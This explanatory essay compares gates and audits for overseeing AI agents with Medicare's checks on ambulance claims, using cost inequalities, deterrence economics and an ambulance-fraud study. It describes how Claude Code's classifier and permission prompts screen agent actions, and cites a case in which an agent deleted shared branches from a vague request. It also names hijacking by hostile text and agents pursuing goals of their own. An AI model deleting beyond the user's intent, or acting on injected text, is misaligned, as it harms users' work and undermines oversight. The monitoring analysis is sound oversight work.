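# Checking AI agent actions before they run or auditing them afterward: lessons from health insurance claims

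## Two points at which to check a claim or an action

Anyone who oversees many decisions can check them at two points. A gate is a check that a decision must pass before it takes effect, and an audit is a review afterward. Health insurers have used both for decades because they pay for services they do not see provided. People who use AI agents now face the same choice. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. Its overseer can hold each action until it passes a check, or let it run and examine the record later.

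In health insurance, for example, an ambulance company might drive a patient with kidney failure to and from regular dialysis and bill Medicare, the US federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities or kidney failure. Medicare should pay only if her condition made an ambulance necessary. It can ask for proof before the rides begin, after the rides but before it pays, or after it has paid.

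The agent case comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account by the AI company Anthropic of its programming agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Some branches are stored on the user's own machine and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match some of them, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Here too, a check could have come before or after the deletion.

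### From the ride to the payment

*Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026) is a chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. It describes how a claim moves through traditional, fee-for-service Medicare, in which the government pays providers for the services they give.

The earliest check on a service is prior authorization, the insurer's approval before a provider delivers the service. Traditional Medicare requires it for a short list: procedures that are often cosmetic, such as eyelid surgery, some spinal implants and injections, and equipment such as braces and power wheelchairs. The list also includes repeated, scheduled ambulance rides. Ambulance companies can choose not to request authorization for these rides, but reviewers then examine their claims before Medicare pays them. Payments for these rides fell 79 percent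 between 2014 and 2024, though the drop alone does not show how many of the missing rides patients needed.

After the rides, the company has a year to submit a claim, a standard electronic form with codes for the patient, the provider, the date, the service and the reason for it. The claim goes to a Medicare administrative contractor, a private firm that processes claims for one region. The contractor runs automated tests, called edits, in three stages. The first stage confirms that the form is complete and the patient is enrolled. The second catches duplicates and looks for a prior-authorization number where the service needs one. The third applies coverage and coding rules, including more than 4.5 million tests for codes that do not belong together or quantities that make no sense, such as a bill for trimming 13 toenails. If the claim is "clean", meaning that it passes all three stages,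 the contractor must by law pay it within 30 days or owe interest.

A few claims leave this automatic track. In prepayment review, clinicians and coders examine a claim after the service but before payment. They ask the ambulance company for the medical records and decide whether the ride met Medicare's rules. Postpayment review is much the same but happens after payment. If the reviewers find an overpayment, the contractor sends the company a letter demanding the money back. People in the field use the term "pay-and-chase" for paying claims first and trying to recover wrong payments later.

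*Claim Review Programs Could Be Improved with Additional Prepayment Reviews* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, says that the contractors and provider groups it interviewed saw few significant differences between prepayment and postpayment review. The two differ in who holds the money during a dispute. A provider keeps the payment through the first two levels of appeal after a postpayment finding, whereas after a prepayment denial it isn't paid while it appeals and earns no interest if it wins. Postpayment review is riskier for the payer, which never recovers some of the money it pays wrongly.

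Recovery auditors are contractors who review claims almost entirely after payment. By law, they are paid a share of the overpayments they recover, so they would earn nothing from a claim that Medicare never paid. Their share was generally between 9 and 17.5 percent at the time of GAO's study. In 2016, GAO recommended that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, ask Congress to let these auditors review claims before payment. As of January 2026, CMS had taken no steps to do so, according to GAO.

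Investigators and courts come last. Specialized contractors look into suspicious billing patterns, visit providers, interview patients, and refer cases to law enforcement. The Justice Department can then sue or prosecute, and the health department's inspector general can exclude a provider from federal health programs.

Whether a step counts as a gate depends on what you want to protect. Prepayment review is a gate for Medicare's money, but it comes too late to protect the patient, who has already taken the ride. Only prior authorization can stop an unnecessary or even harmful service before she receives it.

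People manually reviewed less than 1 percent of the 1.2 billion fee-for-service claims that CMS paid in fiscal 2014, according to GAO, while all of them went through automated edits. GAO's counts for the three main kinds of contractor add up to about 5.2 million manual reviews over 2013 and 2014, or roughly one claim in 460 if CMS paid 1.2 billion claims each year. About 63 percent of those reviews took place before payment. The number of claims has changed little since then. In fiscal 2023, the contractors processed more than 1.1 billion claims, worth $431.5 billion.

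### From the command to the log

An agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model receives the result and proposes the next action. Engineers call each proposal a tool call. Checks before execution happen in the surrounding software, after it receives the proposal.

Claude Code first checks an action against rules written by the user or an employer. A deny rule blocks a kind of action, an ask rule requires a person's approval, and an allow rule lets the action run without asking. The software applies them in that order, so a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, by June 2026. Most of those users had written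 one broad enough to allow nearly anything.

When no rule settles an action, the mode determines what happens to it, according to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's documentation for the product. In manual mode, most edits, shell commands and network requests trigger a permission prompt, a request that a person approve one agent action before it runs. A long session can produce dozens of these prompts, and the person's attention tends to decline as they accumulate, a problem known as approval fatigue. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides in the person's place which proposed actions to run and which to block. Most file reads, and edits inside the project folder, run without this check.

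The command to delete the branches would go to the classifier, which Anthropic's engineers say would block it because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive, and the user may have meant something narrower. The agent then receives the refusal with a reason and can try another approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking a person, if one is available.

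If the action passes, it runs, and the session's transcript records it. Log review is the audit of such records. The branch example became public this way, since Anthropic adapted it from an internal log of incidents. The company has also reviewed logs on a larger scale. In May and June 2026, it took user sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade each on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The important measure in any such review is the detection lag, the time between an action and the discovery that it was harmful. A colleague may discover the deletion the same afternoon or only when she next needs the branch.

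### Counting a check's mistakes

Any check on a claim or an agent's action can make two mistakes. It can stop something acceptable or pass something harmful. Four terms describe how often each mistake happens. To illustrate them, suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, 100 of which are harmful, and the gate performs as Anthropic's classifier did in the company's own tests.

| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
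|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 83 | 400 | 483 |
| Allowed | 17 | 99,500 | 99,517 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1 percent. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that the check wrongly stops, here 400 of 99,900, or 0.4 percent. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the check stops, here 83 percent, and the 17 it misses are false negatives. Precision is the share of stopped actions that are harmful, here 83 of 483, or about 17 percent, so about five in six stopped actions are acceptable. If the base rate were 1 percent, the same classifier would have a precision of about 68 percent.

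The base rate in the table is an assumption. The other two inputs come from Anthropic. The false positive rate is based on 10,000 real tool calls by employees. The catch rate is less reliable because it is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so a few different verdicts would change it by several percentage points.

An audit also has a sampling rate, the share of actions or claims it examines. In one Medicare audit, reviewers check a random sample of fee-for-service claims against medical records each year, and CMS uses the results to estimate how much of the whole program's spending was improper. The 2025 sample was about 37,500 claims according to MedPAC, or roughly one claim in 30,000.

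### Improper payment and fraud

According to CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026), an estimated 6.55 percent of Medicare fee-for-service payments, or $28.83 billion, were improper in fiscal 2025. An improper payment is one that broke the program's rules, whether through fraud, error or missing paperwork. According to MedPAC, insufficient or missing documentation accounted for 68 percent of the fee-for-service total. CMS warns in the fact sheet that the estimate is "not a measure of fraud", though news stories often treat such figures as the size of Medicare fraud. The 6.55 percent is also a share of dollars, so it is not quite a base rate of improper claims.

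Home health care shows how much the rules matter. GAO reports that the improper payment rate for these services rose from 6.1 percent in fiscal 2012 to 51.4 percent in fiscal 2014. According to CMS, the main cause was a new requirement that agencies hold documents showing that the referring provider had examined the patient face to face. Nobody could have told from the rate alone whether the increase came from this requirement or from a rise in fraud.

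Fraud is a narrower category than improper payment, and a claim reviewer cannot establish it. *Common Schemes, Real Harm*, Tillipman's (2026) testimony to a House subcommittee, calls fraud "a legal conclusion". Criminal health care fraud requires proof that someone knowingly and willfully carried out or attempted a scheme to defraud. The False Claims Act, the civil statute behind most of the large settlements, also covers people who recklessly disregard whether a claim is true, and makes violators liable for three times the damages. Neither law covers honest mistakes or ordinary negligence. The ambulance company that lost a doctor's form and the one that invented a patient may have received improper payments of the same amount.

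Harmful agent actions need a similar distinction. Anthropic's engineers list four reasons why an agent might take one: it tries to help but goes further than the user would approve, it misjudges what its action will affect, hostile text in a file or web page hijacks it, or it pursues a goal of its own. A gate should block the action in all four cases, but someone who reads the log later needs to know the reason to decide whether to keep using the agent.

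### What corresponds to what

The payer in health insurance corresponds to the overseer of an AI agent, the provider to the agent, and the patient to a third party who may suffer from a wrong decision, such as the colleague whose branch disappeared. The checks also correspond fairly well. Prior authorization resembles approving an agent's plan before it starts work. Automated edits resemble rules and classifiers, prepayment review resembles a permission prompt, and postpayment review resembles log review. Excluding a provider resembles withdrawing an agent's permissions.

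The comparison is weakest for the patient. She wants the service, and a wrong refusal can hurt her as much as a wrong approval, whereas the colleague asked for nothing. An agent's user also often both wants the task finished and decides whether each step may go ahead, two roles that Medicare keeps separate.

Three differences limit how far lessons from health insurance claims apply to AI agents. The first is that health care providers act for money. A company can profit from an improper claim, and a demand for repayment takes that profit away, so the prospect of an audit may change what the company bills next year. An AI agent has no money to lose, and whether audits can influence its later behavior at all is a separate question.

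Agents are also much faster. A contractor has up to 30 days to pay a clean claim. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted around 45 seconds, and one turn can contain several actions. A review that adds a day to a claim is barely noticeable, but a day spent reviewing an agent's command would take longer than most of the tasks people give agents.

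Finally, an overseer can undo many agent actions exactly. Version control software can return an edited file to its earlier state, whereas nobody can undo an ambulance ride, and Medicare recovers only part of its money. The recoverable share is the part of a loss that someone can still undo or repay once an audit finds it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of nearly a million sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. However, a model made those judgments, and almost half the calls came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo.

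Even there the answer can depend on details the agent may not have checked. Anthropic's engineers describe the branch deletion as irreversible. Yet GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request*, a help page from the largest host of code repositories, explains how to restore a deleted branch if it belonged to a closed pull request (a proposal to merge one branch into another). If the branch never had a pull request, the team could restore it only if somebody still had a copy.

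## The arithmetic of checking before and after

Factories have long faced a simpler version of this choice. A manufacturer that buys parts can inspect each one on arrival, or send them all to the assembly line and repair the products that fail. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave an all-or-none rule for choosing the cheaper option. It depends on only three numbers: how often parts are bad, what an inspection costs, and what a missed defect costs.

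### Inspect everything or nothing

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a quality control newsletter, gives a rule for deciding whether to inspect parts. Suppose a share p of the parts are bad, inspecting a part costs k1, and taking apart and repairing a finished product that contains a bad part costs k2. Inspecting every part costs k1 per part, while inspecting none costs p × k2 per part on average. The factory has to replace each bad part either way, so the replacement cost cancels out. Inspecting every part is therefore cheaper than inspecting none when p is greater than k1/k2, and more expensive when p is smaller.

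In one of Deming's examples, a company tested every integrated circuit that went into its televisions. A test cost $0.30 and a repair cost $30, so testing would have saved money only if more than 1 circuit in 100 was bad. The actual rate was about 1 in 6,700, so without testing, repairs would have averaged less than half a cent per circuit. With 60 circuits in each television, the company wasted nearly $18 per set. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake later cost $500. Checking would therefore save money if more than 1 transaction in 2,000 contained a mistake. The actual rate was 1 in 1,000, so checking every transaction was cheapest.

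Inspecting only some of the parts, such as half, is never cheaper on average than the better of inspecting all or inspecting none. Each inspection costs k1 and saves p × k2 on average, so if one inspection is worth its cost, they all are. This assumes that the parts are alike and that the result for one part carries no information about the next.

The rule helps explain why Medicare's contractors run automated edits on every claim but have people examine fewer than 1 in 100. The average fee-for-service claim is worth about $390, and CMS estimates that 6.55 percent of the money is paid improperly, or about $26 per claim. Having a clinician or coder review every claim would pay for itself only if each review cost less than $26, even if reviewers caught every improper payment. The true limit is lower, because many improper payments merely lacked paperwork. Some kinds of claim are improper far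 more often than others, so it makes sense to apply the rule to each kind separately, and prior authorization can be justified for a few services even when it isn't for the rest.

Deming still wanted factories to inspect some parts. His rule works only if the factory knows p and p is stable, and it can't know either without inspecting. Inspecting a sample measures the defect rate but does little to keep bad parts out. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, gives the example of a supplier whose last million parts included three bad ones. Without inspection, there is a 99.6 percent chance that the next batch of 1,000 parts is all good. Inspecting a random 260 raises that only to 99.7 percent, and reaching 99.9 percent takes 760. But a single bad part in the batch would be strong evidence that the supplier's process had changed. Baudin recommends that the factory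 then inspect every part until the supplier has solved the problem.

Deming wanted to improve the process until inspection could stop, but that may take a long time. Papadakis, an engineer who supervised work on inspection technology, looked at several manufacturing cases in which Deming's rule called for full inspection. In several of them, the process never improved enough for full inspection to stop.

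The rule also depends on missed defects coming to light. Deming assumed that the factory tests every finished product, that a product with a bad part always fails the test, and that the factory can then repair it. In effect, his factory already has a perfect audit and is deciding whether to add a gate. But audits of insurance claims or AI agents may cover only a small share of decisions, reviewers miss things, and some harm is permanent.

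### Comparing a gate with an audit

These complications require a few more symbols. The table lists them with assumed values for two imaginary cases, one with a large loss that is hard to undo and one with a small loss that is easy to undo.

| Symbol | Meaning | Large loss | Small loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | base rate of harmful actions | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| L | loss from one harmful action | $5,000 | $20 |
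| ρ | recoverable share of the loss | 10% | 90% |
| r_g | gate's catch rate | 83% | 83% |
| f | gate's false positive rate | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| B | cost of one wrong block | $1 | $1 |
| c_g | cost of one gate check | $0.002 | $0.002 |
| d | cost of the delay per action | $0.005 | $0.005 |
| s | audit's sampling rate | 5% | 5% |
| r_a | audit's catch rate among the actions it examines | 90% | 90% |
| c_a | cost of one audit check | $0.10 | $0.10 |

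The gate's two error rates match those that Anthropic measured for its classifier. The other values are only illustrations.

A gate has four costs. The overseer pays for the check (c_g) and the delay (d) on every action. A share 1 − p of actions are acceptable, and the gate wrongly blocks a fraction f of them at a cost of B each. Finally, the gate misses a share 1 − r_g of the harmful actions, and each of those causes the full loss. The expected cost per action is therefore:

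c_g + d + (1 − p)fB + p(1 − r_g)L

With an audit, every harmful action runs. The overseer examines a share s of all actions, recognizes a share r_a of the harmful ones among them, and recovers a share ρ of the loss from each. Ignoring the audit's false alarms, the expected cost per action is:

s·c_a + pL(1 − s·r_a·ρ)

The gate is cheaper when the first expression is smaller than the second. Both contain the full expected loss, pL, which cancels out. Moving the remaining terms that involve losses to the left gives:

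pL(r_g − s·r_a·ρ) > c_g + d + (1 − p)fB − s·c_a

The left side is the loss that the gate prevents beyond what the audit recovers. The right side is the additional cost of running the gate. If the gate is perfect and instant and there is no audit, the inequality reduces to pL > c_g, which is Deming's rule.

Leaving out the audit's false alarms favors the audit, though usually not by much. If reviewers wrongly flagged 1 percent of the acceptable actions they examined, and each mistake took a dollar's worth of someone's time to fix, the audit would cost an extra twentieth of a cent per action.

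### A large loss and a small one

In the large-loss case, the expected loss per action is $0.50. The left side of the inequality is about $0.41 and the right side is $0.006, so the gate is clearly better. In the small-loss case, the expected loss per action is $0.002. The left side falls to about $0.0016 while the right side stays at $0.006, so the audit is better.

| Expected cost per action | Large loss | Small loss |
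|---|---|---|
| Gate | $0.096 | $0.0113 |
| Audit of 5% | $0.503 | $0.0069 |
| No check at all | $0.500 | $0.0020 |

In the small-loss case, the audit costs less than the gate, but doing nothing costs less than either. In the large-loss case, the audit costs slightly more than doing nothing. An audit check pays for itself through recoveries only if p·L·r_a·ρ is greater than c_a. Each check costs 10 cents and recovers an average of 4.5 cents in the large-loss case and less than a fifth of a cent in the small-loss case. Sampling more actions would increase the deficit, for the same reason that Deming's factory gains nothing by inspecting half its parts.

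A random audit with these numbers therefore needs another justification. It might give the overseer a reliable estimate of p or change how people behave. Reviewers could also select actions that are more likely to be harmful instead of choosing at random. An audit check would then recover more than it cost if more than 1 in 4,500 of the selected actions were harmful in the large-loss case, or more than about 1 in 160 in the small-loss case.

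To see how firm the two results are, one can change a single input and leave the rest alone.

| Input | Large loss: audit becomes cheaper if | Small loss: gate becomes cheaper if |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (L) | below $73 | above $76 |
| Base rate (p) | below 1 in 690,000 | above 1 in 2,600 |
| Delay cost (d) | above $0.41 | below $0.0006 |
| Cost of a wrong block (B) | above $103 | never |
| Gate's false positive rate (f) | above 41% | never |
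| Gate's catch rate (r_g) | below 1.65% | never |
| Cost of an audit check (c_a) | never | above $0.19 |
| Sampling rate (s) | never | above 9.5% |
| Recoverable share (ρ) | never | never |

In the large-loss case, even a very poor gate would beat the audit. The time the gate takes is a bigger problem. At $60 an hour, about 25 seconds of a person's time costs 41 cents, so a permission prompt that takes longer than that to read and answer costs more than it saves. Wrong blocks matter too, especially in health insurance, where refusing care to a patient who needs it can easily do more than $103 of harm.

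The small-loss result is more sensitive to the assumptions. If harmful actions were four times as common as assumed, the gate would be cheaper than the audit. It would also be cheaper if the overseer audited 10 percent of actions instead of 5 percent, because the audit would cost more.

The last row of the table favors the gate even though the loss is recoverable. An audit of 5 percent of actions with a 90 percent catch rate finds only 4.5 percent of the harmful ones, so being able to undo that harm makes little difference to the total. The two cases differ because of the size of the loss, and the break-even loss rises only from $73 to $76 as the recoverable share goes from 10 to 90 percent. Recoverability matters when the overseer finds most of the harm, but the gate can still be cheaper. If the overseer in the large-loss case audited every action and could undo all the harm it found, the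 audit would be cheaper than the gate only if each check cost less than about 4.6 cents.

### When a penalty can replace a check

The inequality treats p as fixed, but people who expect a check or a penalty may behave differently, which can make an audit worth far more than the money it recovers. Economists have studied this effect by comparing safety regulation with liability. Regulation resembles a check beforehand, since a firm must meet a standard whether or not anything has gone wrong, while liability resembles an audit followed by a bill, since the firm pays for harm after causing it.

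*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether regulation before harm or liability after it is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Firms often know more about their own risks than a regulator does, which favors liability. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers a regulator that knows the average risk but cannot tell which firms are more dangerous. It has to set one standard for all of them, so the safest firms spend too much on precautions and the most dangerous too little. A firm that will have to pay for any harm can instead match its precautions to its own risk. For example, the ambulance company has seen the patient, while Medicare's contractor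 has only a form. But a regulator may have information about a hazard that individual firms lack, and firms that underestimate the hazard will take too little care under liability.

Liability also works only if the injurer expects to pay. In Shavell's model, a firm chooses its level of care, x, to minimize the cost of that care plus the harm it expects to cause. If a(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm, society would want the firm to minimize:

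x + a(x)h

But the firm cannot pay more than its assets, y, and someone sues it only with probability q. What it actually minimizes is:

x + a(x) × q × min(h, y)

Suppose a firm could cause $10 million of harm but has only $1 million in assets and a 50 percent chance of being sued. It will take as much care as if the harm were $500,000, one-twentieth of the true figure. Large firms can have this problem too, if the harm they could cause is large compared with their assets. Victims may fail to sue because they cannot trace the harm to its source, or because it is spread over many people. Improper insurance claims spread harm in a similar way, since each one costs an individual taxpayer almost nothing.

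Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because nobody has to investigate unless harm occurs. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, illustrates this with sprinklers in restaurants. A $2,000 sprinkler system reduces the long-term risk of a fire that would do $100,000 of harm from 4 percent to 1 percent, which prevents $3,000 of expected harm. If it costs $500 to verify that a restaurant has sprinklers, a regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court investigates only after a fire, which happens to 1 percent of the restaurants with sprinklers, so the average cost is $5. Restaurants still install sprinklers, because going without them means an expected liability of $4,000. Random inspections would narrow the gap but not close it, since a regulator has to keep inspecting restaurants even when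 all of them comply.

Shavell assumes, among other simplifications, that the restaurants can pay and that courts make no mistakes. He also notes that an accident may destroy the evidence of whether someone took precautions. This is less of a problem for an overseer who keeps good logs of an agent's actions.

An overseer can get the same saving by waiting for complaints instead of auditing at random. Suppose that, in the small-loss case, people report 80 percent of harmful actions, each investigation costs $1, and 90 percent of each reported loss is recoverable. The total cost would then be about $0.0006 per action, less than a third of the cost of doing nothing and about a tenth of the cost of the random audit. But this works only if victims notice the harm. A colleague will eventually notice that a branch has been deleted, but someone whose data an agent has copied to the wrong place may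 never find out.

Shavell concluded in 1984 that the law broadly follows the four conditions, with liability controlling most ordinary accidents and regulation directly constraining many hazards to health and the environment. His 1983 model also shows that using both is often best. When firms expect to pay for only part of the harm they cause, a regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed that standard. Regulation alone is enough only when the threat is too weak to make any firm do more than the standard requires.

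Economists disagree about whether meeting the standard should protect a firm from liability later. Shavell argues that it shouldn't, because a regulator that checks everyone can examine only a few things, while a court that investigates only after harm can be thorough. Schwartzstein and Shleifer worry more that firms will forgo valuable innovations for fear of lawsuits, so they argue that compliance should sometimes rule out liability and sometimes just reduce the penalty. For AI agents, Shavell's argument seems stronger where the gate is a quick automated check. A classifier that costs a fraction of a cent per command cannot examine everything a later reviewer could, so its approval is a poor reason to exempt an action from the audit.

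### Rare checks and large penalties

If penalties deter people, an overseer may need very few checks. The economist Gary Becker (1968) modeled offenders as weighing the gain from a crime against the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Catching more offenders is expensive, but raising a fine costs the government very little, so the government can save money by checking rarely and punishing heavily.

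Suppose a provider gains $500 from each false claim, and Medicare audits 5 percent of claims and detects 90 percent of the false ones it audits. A false claim then has a 4.5 percent chance of being detected, so a penalty of more than about $11,100 would make it unprofitable. If Medicare audited only 1 percent of claims, it would spend four-fifths less on audits and could deter the provider equally well with a penalty of about $55,600.

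This works only if the provider can pay the penalty. If it has only $20,000, a penalty of $55,600 is in effect a penalty of $20,000, and with a 0.9 percent chance of detection the expected penalty is $180, much less than the gain. The provider must also have a realistic idea of the odds, since it will ignore a penalty it considers impossible. Finally, the reviewers must rarely be wrong, or honest providers will face ruinous bills and may stop treating Medicare patients.

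Very large penalties for minor offenses create another problem, which economists call a loss of marginal deterrence. If a small false claim brings the maximum penalty, a provider has no reason to stop at a small one. Polinsky and Shavell's survey of law enforcement lists marginal deterrence among the complications of the basic theory, along with mistakes and poor knowledge of the odds of a penalty.

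Triple damages under the False Claims Act are modest by Becker's standard. If a company's false claims cost it almost nothing to produce, triple damages would remove the profit only if the chance of having to pay were greater than one in three. Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, but it requires a criminal conviction. Eliason, League and colleagues (2025) found in *Ambulance Taxis* that inability to pay and a low chance of being pursued both weakened deterrence among ambulance companies.

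An AI agent cannot pay a fine, so these conditions apply to the people and companies that build and use it. They may know a great deal about the risk and have plenty of money, or they may be a single user with little money whose agent can damage a large company's systems.

### Rare disasters and unknown base rates

Expected values also hide the difference between frequent small losses and rare enormous ones. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $5,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of losing $5 million both have an expected cost of $0.50, so they count the same in the inequality. But a small company could survive many $5,000 losses and still be unable to survive a single $5 million loss, so it could reasonably pay for a gate against the larger loss even if that gate fails the inequality.

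Rare disasters are also hard to see in the data. If 999 in 1,000 harmful actions cost $20 each and the other costs $1 million, the average loss is about $1,020, well above the level at which the gate becomes cheaper. But an overseer who had studied 300 harmful actions would have a 74 percent chance of never having seen a $1 million loss, and would then estimate the average at $20 and choose the audit. Even Deming's simpler rule has this weakness. Baudin calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but points out that nobody really knows the cost of accepting a defective part, most of which is damage to the company's reputation.

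The base rate can be just as uncertain. Suppose that, in the small-loss case, the overseer thinks p is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 2,000, which favors the gate. But if the true rate is the lower one, the audit would save about $5,800 per million actions. The overseer could benefit from sampling actions to learn which rate is right, and the inequality omits that benefit.

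Even a long run of harmless actions may not justify relying on audits. Baudin estimates the base rate of harm with a formula from Pierre-Simon Laplace, which starts from the assumption that every possible rate is equally likely. After n actions with no harm, it puts the chance that the next one is harmful at 1 in n + 2. A simple average would put the rate at zero after 1,000 harmless actions, which would mean that no check could ever be worthwhile. Under Laplace's formula, the overseer would need about 2,600 clean checks in the small-loss case, and about 690,000 when $5,000 is at stake, before the estimate fell far enough to favor the audit.

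The assumption behind Laplace's formula is pessimistic for a well-tested agent, and better prior evidence would shorten the wait. But all of these estimates assume that p stays the same while the overseer carries out the checks. At a 5 percent sampling rate, the agent takes about 52,000 actions before the overseer completes 2,600 checks. In that time the developer may replace the model, or an attacker may find a way to exploit it.

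## Why recovering money later fell short

Medicare's experience with ambulance rides comes close to a test of these ideas. For years, Medicare mostly paid for the rides and took some of the worst offenders to court. In 2014 it also began requiring advance approval, a few states at a time. This let Eliason and colleagues compare how much each approach reduced spending on the same service.

### Ambulances as taxis

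People whose kidneys have failed usually go to a dialysis center three times a week. Medicare covers an ambulance only if the patient is confined to bed or needs medical care on the way, but many patients who rode in ambulances met neither condition. They were profitable for ambulance companies because they needed little care during the ride and traveled often. Patients who took ambulances to dialysis averaged about 20 one-way rides a month. In some criminal cases, prosecutors alleged that companies paid patients to ride and to recruit others.

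Between 2003 and 2017, Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million ambulance rides for dialysis patients, or about $205 per ride. The number of rides more than tripled between 2003 and 2014, while the number of patients with kidney failure grew by only 54 percent. Over about 25 years, the Justice Department brought 43 criminal cases against ambulance operators over these rides. Eliason and colleagues also found 26 civil cases, which either the government or a whistleblower can start.

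Prior authorization began in December 2014 in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina, where these rides were unusually common. Five more states and the District of Columbia followed in January 2016, and the rest of the country by August 2022. One approval covers a series of rides, and the ambulance company has to renew it periodically.

### What approvals and lawsuits achieved

The researchers totaled rides and payments by month in each of the 94 federal court districts. They then compared districts that had just started prior authorization with districts that had not, over the same months, and did the same for districts where prosecutors or whistleblowers had just filed a first case. The estimates cover the two years after each change.

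| | Payments | Rides | Companies offering the rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | down 68% | down 60% | down 25% |
| First criminal case | down 19% | down 24% | no clear change |
| First civil case | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

The paper's introduction reports a 68 percent fall in rides, but that is the estimate for payments. The paper's estimate for rides works out to about 60 percent.

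Civil cases had no visible effect even on the accused companies, which went on receiving about as much from Medicare as before. Criminal charges nearly ended payments to the accused companies. Other companies in the district cut back too, and the accused companies accounted for only about 15 percent of the savings that followed a first criminal case. So prosecution deterred other companies, though much less than prior authorization did. Further cases in the same district added little, and districts where federal attorneys spent more hours in court had no fewer rides.

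Prior authorization was also cheap. Medicare's chief actuary put the cost of running it nationwide at $38.1 million in the first year and $28.6 million a year after that. The researchers estimate that prior authorization saved more than $300 million in the pilot states in the first two years. They also estimate that a single lawsuit costs the government $250,000 to $300,000.

Medicare would have avoided an estimated 21.2 million rides and saved an estimated $4.8 billion by 2017 if it had required prior authorization everywhere from 2003. These estimates rely on effects measured in the pilot states. Medicare chose several of those states because they had so many of these rides, so the true savings could have been smaller.

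### Why companies had little to fear

Eliason and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. A company commits fraud if its gain is larger than the penalty it expects:

G > (P_crim × F_crim) + (P_civ × F_civ)

G is what Medicare pays the company, minus the company's costs. Each P is the company's estimate of its chance of facing a criminal or civil case, and each F is the penalty if it loses. If R is the amount Medicare paid, the penalties are:

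F_civ = min(3R, assets)

F_crim = min(3R, assets) + J

3R is the triple damages in the False Claims Act, and J is how much the owner would dislike going to prison. As in Shavell's model of liability, a company cannot pay more than it has. But here the owner can also reduce what the company has by spending the money before a case begins.

Many of the companies could not or did not pay. The researchers used public records requests to learn what the government had collected in 27 cases. Collections averaged just under $1.2 million per case, or 51 percent of what the defendants owed. Defendants had paid the full debt in 10 cases and less than a fifth of it in 11.

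Companies that committed fraud were also unlikely to be prosecuted or sued. The researchers estimate that about 1,150 companies may have provided fraudulent rides between 2007 and 2014. Of these, 28 (2.4 percent) faced criminal cases and 44 (3.8 percent) faced civil ones. A prosecutor has to prove that particular patients could have traveled some other way, and may need evidence such as video of a supposedly bedridden patient walking. Few prosecutors had much practice at this. Among government attorneys who had ever led a health care fraud case, the median attorney had handled five criminal ones in their career.

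The expected penalty, which is the chance of a case multiplied by the average amount collected, was about $72,000. Companies that faced cases had received about $5.4 million each from Medicare on average. Ignoring the risk of prison, fraud was profitable for any company whose revenue exceeded its costs by more than 1.4 percent.

The expected penalty was low more because fraudulent companies were unlikely to face a case than because defendants left debts unpaid. If every defendant had paid in full, the expected penalty would have risen only to about $140,000. If every fraudulent company had faced a case and the government had still collected about half of what they owed, the expected penalty would have risen to about $1.2 million. Even that is much less than the $5.4 million in revenue, although some of that revenue may have come from legitimate rides.

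Prior authorization reduces what a company can gain from improper billing, so it works even on a company with no assets and no fear of a lawsuit. Reviewers turned down 65 percent of requests in 2015. They also denied more claims for rides already given. The share denied in the pilot states rose from 5.7 percent in the year before the program to 22.7 percent in January 2015, and from 8.1 to 52.5 percent among companies that left the business when the program began.

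The researchers estimate from these rates that a fraudulent company would lose about 70 percent of its revenue, or $3.8 million. It would profit only if its costs were below about $1.5 million. This calculation seems to assume that a company still pays for the rides that reviewers refuse. A company that canceled those rides would save money and might still profit from the fraudulent requests that reviewers approved. The model may therefore overstate how unprofitable fraud became, but the fall in payments does not depend on the model.

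Not all the companies that left were fraudulent. Among companies that had done less than a fifth of their work in dialysis rides, more than half stopped offering them, perhaps because the paperwork was no longer worth the trouble. The number of companies that provided dialysis patients with only these rides rose from 93 to 120. However, the researchers found that small companies specializing in dialysis rides were especially likely to close, which fits their account of owners who take the money and disappear.

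### Effects on patients

Fewer rides are a saving only if patients can manage without them. Eliason and colleagues found no clear change during the first year in dialysis sessions, deaths, hospital stays for any reason, or hospital stays for excess fluid, which can be a sign of too little dialysis. They could rule out a fall of more than 0.6 percent in dialysis sessions.

The result for deaths is much less certain. About 1 percent of the patients died each month, and the margin of error allows for an increase in that rate of up to about 15 percent, or about 25 percent among patients who had taken at least 100 rides before the change. The estimated changes are close to zero, but the study could not have detected a modest rise in deaths.

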